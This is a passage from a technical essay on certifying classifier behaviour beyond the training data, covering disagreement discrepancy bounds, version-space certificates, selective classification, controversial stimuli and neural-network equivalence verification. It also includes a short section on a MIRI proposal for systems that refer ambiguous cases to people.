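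Labels from the new distribution can sometimes confirm the assumption afterwards. Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm it with near certainty in 55.7% of cases for critics on features and 25.7% for critics on logits, among networks without domain-adversarial training and shifts with at least 500 new inputs. The other cases were undecided. When they gave the critic less and less of the information in the features, the bounds became tighter, but beyond some point they failed for many of the shifts.

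### Inputs that are both old and new

The critic is rewarded for agreeing with the network on old inputs and disagreeing with it on new ones, so the two rewards conflict on inputs that are common in both distributions. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that this conflict makes training unstable and produces critics that disagree more than necessary. They train another classifier to estimate how likely each input is to be new, and reduce the critic's reward for disagreeing on inputs that could easily be old. Their bounds were tighter on several real datasets and remained reliable.

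This also assumes that the network's errors on the overlapping inputs make up no larger a share of the new distribution than of the old one. That can fail even if the network is no worse at labelling those inputs. Suppose they make up 40% of the old distribution and 50% of the new one, and the network mislabels a tenth of them in both. Its errors on them then rise from 4% of all old inputs to 5% of all new ones. Mishra and Liu also extend the original bound to cases where the correct labels differ between the two distributions, but the extended bound again includes a term like λ that can't be measured without new labels.

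In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found a problem that makes the bound too low instead. Training can't directly maximize a count of disagreements, because tiny changes to the critic usually leave the count unchanged. Researchers therefore use a smoother loss as a substitute. A substitute is consistent if minimizing it perfectly, with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic, also maximizes the true discrepancy. Marchant and colleagues prove that the losses in Rosenfeld and Garg's paper and in an earlier paper on detecting harmful shifts are inconsistent when there are more than two labels.

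Take the same overlapping inputs, which make up 40% of the old distribution and 50% of the new one, and suppose there are ten labels. Disagreeing on all of them would raise the discrepancy by 50 − 40 = 10 percentage points, so the best critic disagrees. Let p be the probability that the critic gives to the network's label. The loss from the earlier paper rewards the critic for spreading the rest of its probability evenly over the other nine labels. It is lowest at

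$$p=\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.5}\approx 0.44$$

with about 0.06 on each of the others. The network's label still has the highest probability, so the critic agrees with the network and misses the 10 points. With ten labels, this mistake affects inputs that are between 11% and 100% as common in the old distribution as in the new one. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the range is 56% to 100%. With two labels, neither loss has the problem.

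Marchant and colleagues propose a new loss for disagreement, −ln(1 − p), which doesn't depend on how the critic distributes the remaining probability. They claim to prove that it is consistent, but the proof appears to contain an error. One step assumes that the most probable label must have a probability above one half, which isn't guaranteed when there are more than two labels. In the example above, the new loss is also lowest at p ≈ 0.44. It is the same whether the other 0.56 all goes to one label, in which case the critic disagrees with the network, or is spread evenly over nine labels, in which case the critic still agrees. Minimizing the new loss can therefore give the right answer but doesn't guarantee it, so the case for using it depends on the experiments.

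The results are fairly encouraging. The new loss gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and network. For networks with domain-adversarial training, the bound failed 13 times with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and 6 times with the new one. But with either loss, the bound failed more often than it should when δ was small.

A larger discrepancy also makes the bound looser. The table gives some of Marchant and colleagues' results on ordinary shifts. They ran each case only once and warn against reading much into any single row.

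| Shift | True error | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a re-collected version | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to pixelated images | 32.0% | 47.9% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-100 to altered contrast | 33.0% | 94.2% | 100% |
| product photographs to art | 45.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 13 object classes, to new subtypes | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |

The bound of 100% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, is valid but useless. In the last row, the bound from the new loss is below the true error, so a better training loss doesn't guarantee a valid bound.

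Marchant and colleagues also altered some of the new images very slightly to make the bound fail. In one task with 17 classes, altering half the images raised the true error to 83.7%, above the bounds of 75.0% with the old loss and 80.1% with the new one. This is unsurprising, because Rosenfeld and Garg assume that nobody has chosen the new data to mislead the method. The bound is therefore a poor defence against someone who controls the inputs.

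### Detecting a harmful shift

Sometimes we only need to know whether to stop using a network. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022), mentioned above, uses trained disagreement as an alarm, which can work with as few as ten new inputs. A shift counts as harmful if it takes the inputs outside the range where we can expect the network to generalize. For example, moving every object to the left would not necessarily be harmful, because a vision network might handle off-centre objects well.

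Their test, the Detectron, trains classifiers to fit the old labelled data but disagree with the network on a small set of new inputs. Each of the N new inputs gets a weight of 1/(N + 1), so disagreeing on all of them is worth less than getting one more old input right. Later classifiers concentrate on the new inputs where the earlier ones still agree with the network. Flexible classifiers can usually disagree with the network on part of any small set, so Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh inputs from the old distribution. They flag the new set if the classifiers disagree with the network significantly more often on it than on those fresh inputs.

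Marchant and colleagues tried their loss in this test on heart-disease data with five levels of severity. With 10 new inputs, the AUROC for distinguishing shifted from unshifted samples rose from 0.821 with the other loss to 0.908 with theirs. With 20, it rose from 0.913 to 0.984, and with 50 it was almost perfect for both losses.

An alarm means that classifiers that fit the old data can easily disagree with the network on the new inputs, but the network's answers could still be right. The test can also miss a failure if the classifiers it trains can't avoid the network's mistake without doing worse on the old data. Since the test uses no new labels, it can't detect when the correct answers change but the inputs stay the same.

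The Detectron needs the old training data every time it runs, which may be impractical for a hospital that bought its network from someone else. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) introduces D3M, a monitor that also relies on disagreement but doesn't need the training data once the network is in use. Under certain assumptions, it reliably detects shifts that make the network worse and rarely raises false alarms about other shifts. In practice its detection rate varied more from run to run, so it needs more careful tuning beforehand.

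## Certificates that assume a list of possible concepts

The critic's bound applies to a distribution as a whole. We can get a guarantee about a single input if we make the stronger assumption that the true concept is on a known list of candidates. We cross out every candidate that contradicts a labelled example. If all the remaining candidates give a new input the same label, that label must be right, however far the input is from the training data.

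The list of possible concepts is called the hypothesis class. The concepts in it that are consistent with the training data form the version space, and the inputs on which all of those concepts agree form the agreement region.

*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with a man called Aldo, who enjoys his water sport only on some days. Six features, such as sky, wind and humidity, distinguish 96 kinds of day. The hypothesis class contains 973 rules, nearly all of which require particular values for some features and ignore the rest, as in "sunny and warm". Four labelled days eliminate all but six rules. All six predict yes for one new day and no for another, so we know both labels without knowing which rule is correct. For a third day, three rules predict yes and three predict no.

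### How the certificate depends on the class

Suppose the inputs are numbers, with 1 and 3 labelled no and 5 and 7 labelled yes. If the class contains only rules of the form "yes above a threshold", the thresholds that fit the data all lie between 3 and 5. Every rule that fits the data therefore labels 1,000 yes, which certifies the label of an input more than a hundred times larger than any in the data.

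The class could also contain intervals, which are rules of the form "yes from a to b". The same data would then give no certificate, because the intervals from 4 to 10 and from 4 to 2,000 both fit the data but disagree at 1,000.

| Rules in the class | Certainly no | Undecided | Certainly yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| thresholds | 3 and below | between 3 and 5 | 5 and above |
| thresholds and intervals | 3 and below | between 3 and 5, and above 7 | 5 to 7 |
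| every possible rule | 1 and 3 | everything else | 5 and 7 |

The last row is the counting argument from the first section. With no restriction on the class, the agreement region contains only the labelled inputs. A certificate for any other input therefore depends partly on the data and partly on the restriction, and at 1,000 it depends mostly on the restriction.

### Numbers settle more than labels do

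An unknown function can be much easier to identify when it comes from a class of functions with numerical outputs. For example, any two straight lines that agree at two points agree everywhere. If the unknown function is a straight line, a + bx, with the value 3 at x = 1 and the value 7 at x = 3, then a + b = 3 and a + 3b = 7. So a = 1 and b = 2, and the value at x = 1,000 must be 2,001.

A threshold rule has only one unknown, but no finite sample of yes-or-no labels determines it exactly, because each label gives only an inequality, such as "the threshold is below 5". A numerical value would give an equation. Two threshold rules that agree on a million labelled inputs can still differ between the highest input labelled no and the lowest labelled yes.

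The advantage of numerical outputs depends on exact measurements. If each of the two values could be off by 0.1, the slope could be too, and the prediction at 1,000 could be off by nearly 100. The threshold rules give different labels between 3 and 5 but the same label at 1,000. So classifiers in a class can agree on a distant input while disagreeing on a nearby one.

### A few training examples as a proof

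A doctor may want to know why a classifier made a recommendation. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) proposes answering with a short list of past cases. The list is a certificate if every rule in the assumed class that fits those cases gives the new patient the same label. The doctor can then check those cases and ignore the rest of the training data.

To allow for mistakes in the data, they let up to b of the labels be wrong. A subset S′ of the training data certifies label y for input x if some rule in the class H makes at most b mistakes on S′, and

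$$\text{every } h\in H \text{ with at most } b \text{ mistakes on } S' \text{ has } h(x)=y$$

In the threshold example, the yes at 5 is enough to certify a yes at 1,000 when b = 0, but not when b = 1, because that label might be the wrong one. The labels at 5 and 7 together are enough when b = 1, since any rule that assigns no to 1,000 must also assign no to 5 and 7, contradicting both labels. The input 6 loses its certificate when b = 1, because a threshold between 6 and 7 contradicts only the label at 5.

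Half-planes give a two-dimensional version. Each rule in this class draws a straight line across the plane and answers yes on one side of it. Put positives at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), and a negative at (−2,−2). What label should (1,1) get? We can write it as a weighted average of the three positives:

$$(1,1)=\tfrac12(0,0)+\tfrac14(4,0)+\tfrac14(0,4)$$

A half-plane rule computes a score αu + βv + γ for the point (u,v) and labels the point yes if the score is positive. The score at (1,1) is the same weighted average of the scores at the three positive examples. These scores are all positive, so their average is too, and the rule must label (1,1) yes.

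Three examples would be enough even with a million positives. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point inside the region spanned by a set of points on the plane also lies inside a triangle formed by three of them. In d dimensions, d + 1 examples are enough.

The same class can certify points far outside the triangle. Along the line from (−2,−2) to (0,0), the score rises from negative to positive. Because it changes at a constant rate, it keeps rising past (0,0), so (1000,1000) must be positive. But (1000,0) is undecided. The certified positives are the triangle and the shadow it would cast if there were a lamp at the negative point.

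### How long a certificate can get

The maximum length a certificate can need depends on the hollow star number of the class. A hollow star is a set of labelled examples that no rule in the class fits. If we remove any one example, however, some rule in the class fits the rest. The hollow star number s is the size of the largest hollow star.

The link to certificates is easiest to see when no labels are wrong. Suppose every example in a certificate is necessary, and we add the new input with the opposite label. No rule fits the enlarged set, because the certificate forces the original label. But if we drop any one example, some rule fits the rest. The enlarged set is therefore a hollow star and has at most s members, so the certificate has at most s − 1. Blum and colleagues prove that some certificates need exactly s − 1 examples.

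For thresholds, the largest hollow star is a yes below a no, so a certificate never needs more than one example. With intervals added, the largest hollow star is a yes, a no and a yes in that order, so a certificate needs at most two examples. For instance, yes labels at 5 and 7 certify a yes at 6. For half-planes, a certificate needs at most three examples.

Some very simple classes need long certificates. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 suspects is guilty. To certify that the last one is guilty, we have to show that the other 999 are innocent, because any suspect we left out could be the guilty one. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, so a low VC dimension doesn't guarantee short certificates. If up to two labels may be wrong, the longest certificate needs three copies of each example showing that a suspect is innocent, or 2,997 examples.

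### Inputs outside the training support

Blum and colleagues show that a certificate can exist even for a new input that could never have appeared in training. If a correctly labeled sample of some size has any chance of forcing the input's label, then a large enough sample will almost certainly contain a certificate with at most (b + 1)(s − 1) examples, even if b of the labels are wrong.

The proof divides a sample into batches. With a large enough sample, at least 2b + 1 batches would each force the input's label if all their own labels were correct. At most b of these batches can contain one of the b wrong labels, so at least b + 1 have only correct labels. The proof then joins a short certificate from each of those. This works because a rule that mislabels the input must make at least one mistake in each certificate, and so more than b in total.

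The number of examples needed depends on how well a wrong answer can hide. Let h* be the true concept and D the training distribution. Blum and colleagues define the certificate coefficient of x as

$$\varepsilon_x=\inf_{h\in H,\;h(x)\ne h^*(x)} P_{z\sim D}\big[h(z)\ne h^*(z)\big]$$

The quantity ε_x is the smallest share of training inputs that a rule can get wrong if it also gets x wrong (or the limit of such shares, if no rule reaches it). The required sample size grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε_x.

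An input far outside the support of the training distribution can be much easier to certify than one inside it. Suppose the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 10 and the true rule is "yes above 4". A threshold rule that misclassifies the input 1,000 must say no to everything between 4 and 10, which is 60% of the training distribution. One positive example rules out all such rules, and four random examples include a positive about 97% of the time. For the input 4.1, a wrong threshold could differ from the true one on only 1% of training inputs, so we would need about 299 random examples for a 95% chance of a certificate.

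If the class includes intervals, the coefficient at 1,000 is zero, because the interval from 4 to 10 is right on practically every training input but wrong at 1,000. No amount of data from this distribution would produce a certificate there.

### Learners that can decline to answer

A learner can use the agreement region by answering only inside it. To test an input, the learner adds it to the training data with the label yes and looks for a rule that fits, then does the same with the label no. If only one label works, the learner answers with that label. For half-planes, this is a quick calculation. For neural networks, it would mean retraining for each label, and a failed attempt to fit one of them wouldn't prove that no network fits.

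*Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, introduced KWIK, a framework for learners that influence which examples they see, as in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the results of its own actions. A KWIK learner's inputs need not be independent draws from a fixed distribution. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", after which it receives the correct answer.

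If the class is finite and the labels have no noise, a KWIK learner can answer whenever the version space is unanimous. Each "I don't know" then removes at least one rule, so a class of N rules leads to at most N − 1 of them. For example, there are 1,001 threshold rules on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and if the inputs arrive in increasing order and the answer is always no, the learner has to say "I don't know" all 1,000 times. If the threshold can be any real number, somebody could forever keep choosing inputs inside the shrinking gap where the remaining rules disagree.

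El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, which is the share of inputs the classifier answers. With noise-free labels and the true concept in the class, a learner that answers only where all concepts consistent with its training examples agree never makes a mistake, but its coverage is lower. For thresholds, a learner with 999 random examples declines at most 0.2% of new inputs from the training distribution on average. If the distribution changes, the answers remain correct but coverage can fall sharply. For example, if all the new inputs were very close to the true threshold, the learner might never answer.

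PQ learning, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2020, explicitly handles the change in distribution. The learner has labelled examples from a distribution P and unlabelled examples from another distribution, Q. It must give few wrong answers on Q and decline few inputs from P. One method repeatedly searches for a rule much like the critic in the previous section, and declines to answer wherever that rule and the chosen classifier disagree.

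PQ learning doesn't guarantee that the learner will answer most inputs from Q. If half of those inputs are near 1,000, a learner restricted to thresholds can answer them, but one that also considers intervals would have to decline. Declining is reasonable, but it may be of little use to someone who needs the answers.

### Choosing which examples to label

So far the examples have arrived at random or in an order somebody else chose. A helpful teacher could choose much more informative ones. A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. It determines every label, whereas a certificate determines only one. For thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, a no at 4 and a yes at 5 form a teaching set for the threshold at 5.

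The teacher must already know the concept. A learner that doesn't know it can ask about the middle input first and halve the version space with each question, which takes at most 10 questions for the 1,001 threshold rules. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* recommends such questions whenever some input splits the remaining rules evenly.

If a few examples can reveal the whole concept, the best training data may look nothing like the inputs the learner later faces. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves that this can happen for learners with limited computing time. In one construction, each concept labels strings of n bits and has its own n-bit secret key. Anyone with the key can compute all the labels quickly. Without it, the labels look random to any efficient program, except on n particular strings whose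 labels spell out the key.

Suppose n is 100 and the test inputs are random strings. A training example from the same distribution has a chance of about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ of being one of the revealing strings, so for large n an efficient learner does hardly better than guessing. If training instead uses only the 100 revealing strings, the learner sees them all after about 520 random draws on average. It can then read off the key and label every string correctly.

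The 100 strings act as a teaching set, although they cover almost none of the test distribution. The learner can generalize from them because the class contains exactly one concept for each key.

The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it. The result also depends on the time limit, because a learner with unlimited time could test all 2¹⁰⁰ keys against ordinary examples. Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural cases exist. I expect practical cases to be much milder, but a good set of examples of an everyday concept may also include many borderline cases that rarely occur in use.

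### Inductive ambiguity identification

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied these ideas to AI safety in the mid-2010s. She wanted a way to learn concepts, including moral ones, that would still be right in situations unlike the training data. MIRI's 2016 research agenda called the problem "inductive ambiguity identification". The aim is a system that detects when its training data don't determine the label of a new case, and refers such cases to a person.

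Taylor compared several guarantees from learning theory. The standard ones stop applying when the distribution changes. Others limit the total number of mistakes on any sequence of inputs, but not when the mistakes happen, so one could happen on the decision that matters most. She therefore favoured active learning, in which the system looks for inputs on which the remaining candidate concepts disagree and asks about those.

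In a toy example from discussion of the idea, an AI system considers four possible goals: more cancer, less cancer, more years of healthy life, and fewer years of healthy life. It asks a person whether removing a tumour is good. The person says yes, which rules out the first and last goals. It then asks whether killing everyone is good, since that would also end cancer. The person says no, which leaves only "more years of healthy life".

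Two questions are enough here because each one halves the list. Taylor pointed out that realistic classes can be much harder to split. Suppose the class contains a rule h and, for each of 1,000 inputs, a variant that differs from h on that input alone. If h is correct, each question eliminates only one variant, so the learner needs 1,000 questions. The smallest teaching set for h contains all 1,000 inputs. A class of computer programs would contain many such variants. A preference for short programs might help, but then we would be relying on simplicity instead of a certificate.

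People could judge written descriptions of moral decisions, but the system would first have to translate its model of the situation into such a description. The translation could leave out whatever made the case ambiguous.

One reader suspected that the guarantee depended mostly on the choice of class, and Taylor largely agreed. A class general enough to contain the right concept is usually hard to split, so choosing one that is easy to split may leave the concept out. If the class contains the right concept, the labels are correct, and nobody rules the concept out by accident, the system either finds it or reports uncertainty. If the class doesn't contain it, the system can report something false as certain.

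### When the true concept isn't on the list

Suppose the numbers in the threshold example are doses of a drug in milligrams, and "yes" means the patient gets better. One and three milligrams don't help, while five and seven do. If we assume the concept is a threshold, these labels certify that 1,000 milligrams will also help. But the drug may be poisonous above 10 milligrams. The true concept would then be an interval, and the certificate wouldn't hold, even though every label is correct and every step of the reasoning is valid.

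The rules that fit the training examples can all agree and still be wrong if the true concept is not on the list. In a variant of the Aldo example, he enjoys his sport only when the sky is sunny or cloudy, but none of the 973 rules can express "or". After one sunny day and one cloudy day that he enjoys, with the rest of the weather the same, every rule that fits both days allows any sky. All of these rules therefore wrongly predict that he will enjoy an otherwise identical rainy day.

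If somebody then labels a rainy day, no rule in the class fits all three examples. An empty version space is a warning that either the class or one of the labels is wrong. But we get this warning only after someone has checked an input where the certificate fails, which in the drug example might mean giving somebody 1,000 milligrams.

Several frameworks relax the assumption, but their guarantees are weaker. *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* allows the class to represent the environment with some error. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, show that under certain conditions a learner that may decline to answer can match the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers. The share it declines shrinks as the data grow. However, the method requires finding the rule with the fewest training errors, which can be computationally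 very hard, so they use an approximation in practice. Matching the best rule in the class also doesn't help if that rule is wrong, as with the best threshold rule for small doses, which still recommends 1,000 milligrams.

Making the class larger protects against this, but soon nothing can be certified. Neural networks, like the two tumour detectors in the previous section, are usually too flexible, and even linear probes can be. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probe read activations with thousands of dimensions, far more than it had training examples. With so many dimensions, the examples almost never determine a new point's label, because some linear rule that fits every ally trial labels the point yes and another labels it no. This is consistent with the two probes agreeing on allies but not on rivals.

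### A correct list and misread evidence

The list can also be correct even if the evidence is wrong. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated bird pictures. Each of its 50 classes has a unique combination of beak, wings, eyes, feet and tail. The paper's ontology is a table that lists the parts of every class. It is correct because the pictures were generated from the same definitions.

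The models first identify the parts in a picture, then rule out every class that doesn't match them. If exactly one class remains, they issue a certificate for it. This is the version-space method again, with the 50 classes as the candidates and the identified parts as the data.

The training pictures left out 10 classes but included every variant of every part. A new bird might therefore have a familiar beak and a familiar wing that had never appeared together in training. The first two models in the table use the whole picture to identify all the parts. One is a standard concept bottleneck model, which predicts the parts and then the class. The other is a concept embedding model, a related design with a richer internal description of each part.

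| Model | Unseen-class pictures with a certificate | Wrong certificates | Wrong after retraining on visible parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| concept bottleneck, whole picture | 46% | 93.3% | 60.1% |
| concept embedding, whole picture | 46% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| separate reader for each part, whole picture | 32% | 33.0% | 5.6% |
| separate reader for each part, sees only that part | 52% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The concept bottleneck model identified parts with 94% to 99% accuracy on familiar classes, but its accuracy on tails fell to 26% on the new classes. Ngo and colleagues found that the model partly inferred one part from another. If a certain beak had usually appeared with a certain wing, the model might predict that wing whatever the picture showed. The predicted parts then matched a familiar class exactly, so the method issued a certificate. In a retrained version of the model, 99.8% of the wrong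 certificates named a class from training.

The figures of 93% and 94% partly reflect the usual way of training these models. Many FunnyBirds pictures have parts missing, but the standard labels still describe those parts, which trains the model to guess. The last column gives results after training only on visible parts and ignoring readings of parts that a separate detector couldn't find. This helped the separate readers most, but most of the first two models' certificates were still wrong.

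Showing each reader only its own part nearly solved the problem on these birds but somewhat reduced accuracy on familiar classes. Ngo and colleagues then used this model's readings to test how errors in the list affect the certificates. With 5% of the table's entries replaced by wrong ones, 4.4% of certificates were wrong, and with 30% replaced, 38% were. The method didn't reliably abstain when the table was wrong.

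They also measured how many misreadings a certificate could tolerate. For each rival class, they counted the part readings that rule it out, and d is the lowest count. If the certificate is wrong, the true class is one of the rivals, so at least d readings must be wrong. A single misreading therefore cannot make a certificate with d = 2 wrong, just as b wrong labels cannot make Blum and colleagues' certificates wrong. For the model with isolated readers, 22 of the 3,529 certificates with d = 1 were wrong, and none of the 1,195 with a higher d were.

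Real traffic signs were much harder. With isolated readers, 67% of certificates on new combinations were still wrong, down from 99.8%, mostly because the readers misread the pictograms. All 29 certificates with d = 2 were wrong. In 16 of them, a single reader misread both the pictogram and the text, so one failure produced two errors that were counted as separate.

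## Looking for a disagreement in a whole region of inputs

The certificates in the previous section relied on a list that contains the true concept. We don't need a list if both classifiers are programs we can run and inspect, such as a network and a compressed copy of it. We can choose a region of inputs, such as every picture that differs only slightly from a given photograph, and ask whether the two classifiers disagree anywhere in it.

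Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and looking for different outputs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), which concerns different implementations of the same model, notes that such testing gives empirical evidence of equivalence, not a formal proof. What a test can show depends on how we choose the inputs. We can draw them at random or search for ones that cause a disagreement. For small networks, we can sometimes replace the test with a proof.

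### Drawing inputs evenly

Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026), in *Rashomon Alignment*, measure how often two classifiers agree, first on held-out data and then on inputs drawn uniformly from a box that covers the range of each feature in the training data. With uniform sampling, equally sized parts of the box count equally, however little data they contain.

The two rates can be very different. In an artificial example with two features, a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) and a small neural network both have 94% accuracy, but they agree on only 45% of the box. Each is wrong on 6% of the test data, so the 55% of the box where they disagree contains at most 12% of that data.

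Santos and colleagues also compared two decision trees on each of 92 real datasets. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests to its features. One tree was complete, and the other was the same tree with some tests pruned. On several datasets, the trees agreed on more than 80% of the held-out data but less than 30% of the uniform inputs.

These figures may be weak evidence about ordinary pruning. Santos and colleagues say they chose the strongest pruning setting, which normally removes all or nearly all of a tree's questions. The pruned tree would then give almost all inputs the most common label. If 90% of patients are healthy, a tree that labels everyone healthy agrees with a perfect tree on 90% of patients, however much the two differ over the rest of the box.

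Santos and colleagues claim that if two models agree uniformly across the space, they must also agree on any sample from it, including the test data. This follows only if the agreement is perfect. If two classifiers agree on 95% of the box, all the data could lie in the other 5%. One of their own examples contradicts the claim. A logistic regression and a decision tree agree on 95% of the box, but their accuracies differ by 12 percentage points, so they must disagree on at least 12% of the test data.

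A sample can't establish perfect agreement either. If 1,000 uniform inputs show no disagreement, the statistical bound from the section on random seeds still allows disagreement on about 0.3% of the box, and the data could be concentrated there. The general relationship is

$$\big|\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{data}}(f,g)-\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{uniform}}(f,g)\big|\le \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. If all the data lie in 1% of the box, TV is at least 0.99, and the bound tells us almost nothing.

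The uniform rate also depends on the scale used to record a feature. Suppose the only feature is an income between $1 and $1,000,000, and two classifiers disagree only below $1,000. They agree on 99.9% of uniformly drawn incomes. If the dataset records the logarithm of income instead, they agree on only 50% of uniform draws.

Images drawn uniformly at random are almost all noise. A picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, most of them black. If we choose the brightness of each pixel uniformly at random, the chance that at least half of them fall in the darkest tenth of the range is less than 1 in 10¹⁷³. The uniform agreement rate of two digit classifiers therefore measures how often they give the same label to noise, and it could be 100% even if they disagreed on every digit.

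### Searching for controversial images

A search can find disagreements that random sampling would almost never find. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) developed such a search in *Controversial stimuli* to find out which image classifiers best predict what people see. A controversial stimulus is an image to which two models give clearly different labels.

To make one, they choose two models, A and B, and two labels, such as 7 and 3. They start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase the score

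$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

where p_A(7) is the probability that A gives to the image containing a 7. The score is high only if A detects a 7 and no 3 while B detects a 3 and no 7. If the four terms are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, for example, the score is 0.80. They keep images that score at least 0.75.

The search doesn't need a correct label. People judge the image only after the search ends, and because the two models disagree about it, their answer counts against at least one of them. This avoids the assumption researchers usually have to make with adversarial examples (images altered to fool a classifier), that the alteration hasn't changed the right answer.

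In the digit experiment, Golan and colleagues compared nine models. They showed 30 people 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of models, along with 100 ordinary digits. The participants rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. A second experiment, with two groups of 30 people, compared seven models on small photographs of objects.

When both models had learned only to assign labels, the images usually looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong. One of these models had also trained on pictures that weren't digits, but it still detected digits in the meaningless images. Generative models, which learn what the images in each class look like, did better. When one of them was paired with a label-only digit model, the image almost always looked like the digit that the generative model had detected.

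A generative model predicted people's ratings best for digits, and a model that combined both kinds of training did best for objects. On the ordinary digits alone, however, the label-only models predicted the ratings better than the generative models did, so testing only on ordinary images would have given a different ranking. The average of the other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

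These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the images were tiny and the models are old. Golan and colleagues also used only one trained copy of each model, and they acknowledge that another copy might behave differently. The method is still useful, but a failed search doesn't prove that the two models agree throughout the region, because the search may have got stuck before finding a disagreement.

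Programs that verify neural networks now run similar searches. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) compared their program, VeryDiff, with the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN. On one set of digit-recognition networks, α,β-CROWN found 110 cases where a network and its pruned copy gave outputs too far apart, while VeryDiff found 62. Teuber and colleagues suspect the difference comes from α,β-CROWN's techniques for finding adversarial examples. VeryDiff was much better at proving that no such case exists.

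### What an equivalence proof establishes

Equivalence verification tries to prove that two networks f₁ and f₂ match on every input in a region X. The match can be defined in two ways. The networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance ε:

$$|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x\in X$$

If the networks have several outputs, this must hold for each output. They are Top-1 equivalent if they give the same label the highest score on every input in X.

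Neither property implies the other. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 differ very little from scores of 0.49 and 0.51, but the top label changes. Scores of 1 and 0 differ greatly from scores of 100 and 0, but the top label stays the same.

A proof of Top-1 equivalence means that the agreement rate is 100% for every distribution of inputs within X, even if the inputs are rare, chosen by an attacker or unlike the training data.

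Such proofs are hard to find. Both problems are coNP-complete (Teuber and colleagues proved this for Top-1 equivalence). A disagreement is easy to check once found, but every known method for proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case. Most of the networks in this research use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

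Verifiers avoid checking every combination by calculating bounds on what each layer can output. For two similar networks, it helps to bound the difference between them directly, a method that Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020. Suppose the values entering a layer are x in the first network and y in the second, and let d = x − y. If the layers have weights W₁ and W₂ and constants b₁ and b₂, the difference after the weighted sums is

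$$(W_1x+b_1)-(W_2y+b_2)=W_1d+(W_1-W_2)\,y+(b_1-b_2)$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers. The other terms add the difference between the two layers, which is small if one network is a lightly edited copy of the other. The ReLU function can shrink a difference but can't increase it or reverse its sign. Repeating these two steps for every layer gives a bound on the difference between the final outputs.

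### A two-neuron example

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a small network that is easy to work through by hand. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

$$f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

Suppose f₂ is a copy of f₁ with one weight changed from −1 to −0.9, so that its second neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − 0.9x₂). The table compares bounding each network separately with bounding f₂ − f₁ directly.

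| Quantity | f₁ | f₂ | Difference, tracked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| first neuron | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| second neuron, before ReLU | −1 to 1 | −0.9 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| second neuron, after ReLU | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| output | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 0.1 |

The separate bounds allow the outputs to differ by as much as 3, because they don't account for both networks receiving the same input. The direct calculation does, and it shows that the second neurons differ by (x₁ − 0.9x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 0.1x₂. This difference is at most 0.1, and ReLU can't increase it, so the networks are ε-equivalent on the whole square for ε = 0.1. No smaller tolerance would work, because the outputs at (1, 1) are 2 and 2.1.

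Real verifiers use more precise bounds called zonotopes, which track how each value depends on the inputs. But separate zonotopes for the two networks still lose information at neurons that could be on or off. For two identical copies of f₁, they allow a difference of up to 0.5 with the usual treatment of ReLU. Athavale and colleagues use a looser treatment and get 1. Tracking the difference between the copies directly gives exactly 0.

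Now suppose each network labels an input "yes" if its output is above 1. At (0.49, 0.5), f₁ gives 0.99 and f₂ gives 1.03, so the labels differ and the networks are not Top-1 equivalent. They disagree on about 0.7% of the square. But f₂ is never lower than f₁ and never more than 0.1 higher, which proves that the labels match everywhere except possibly where f₁ is between 0.9 and 1.

### Agreement where the original network is confident

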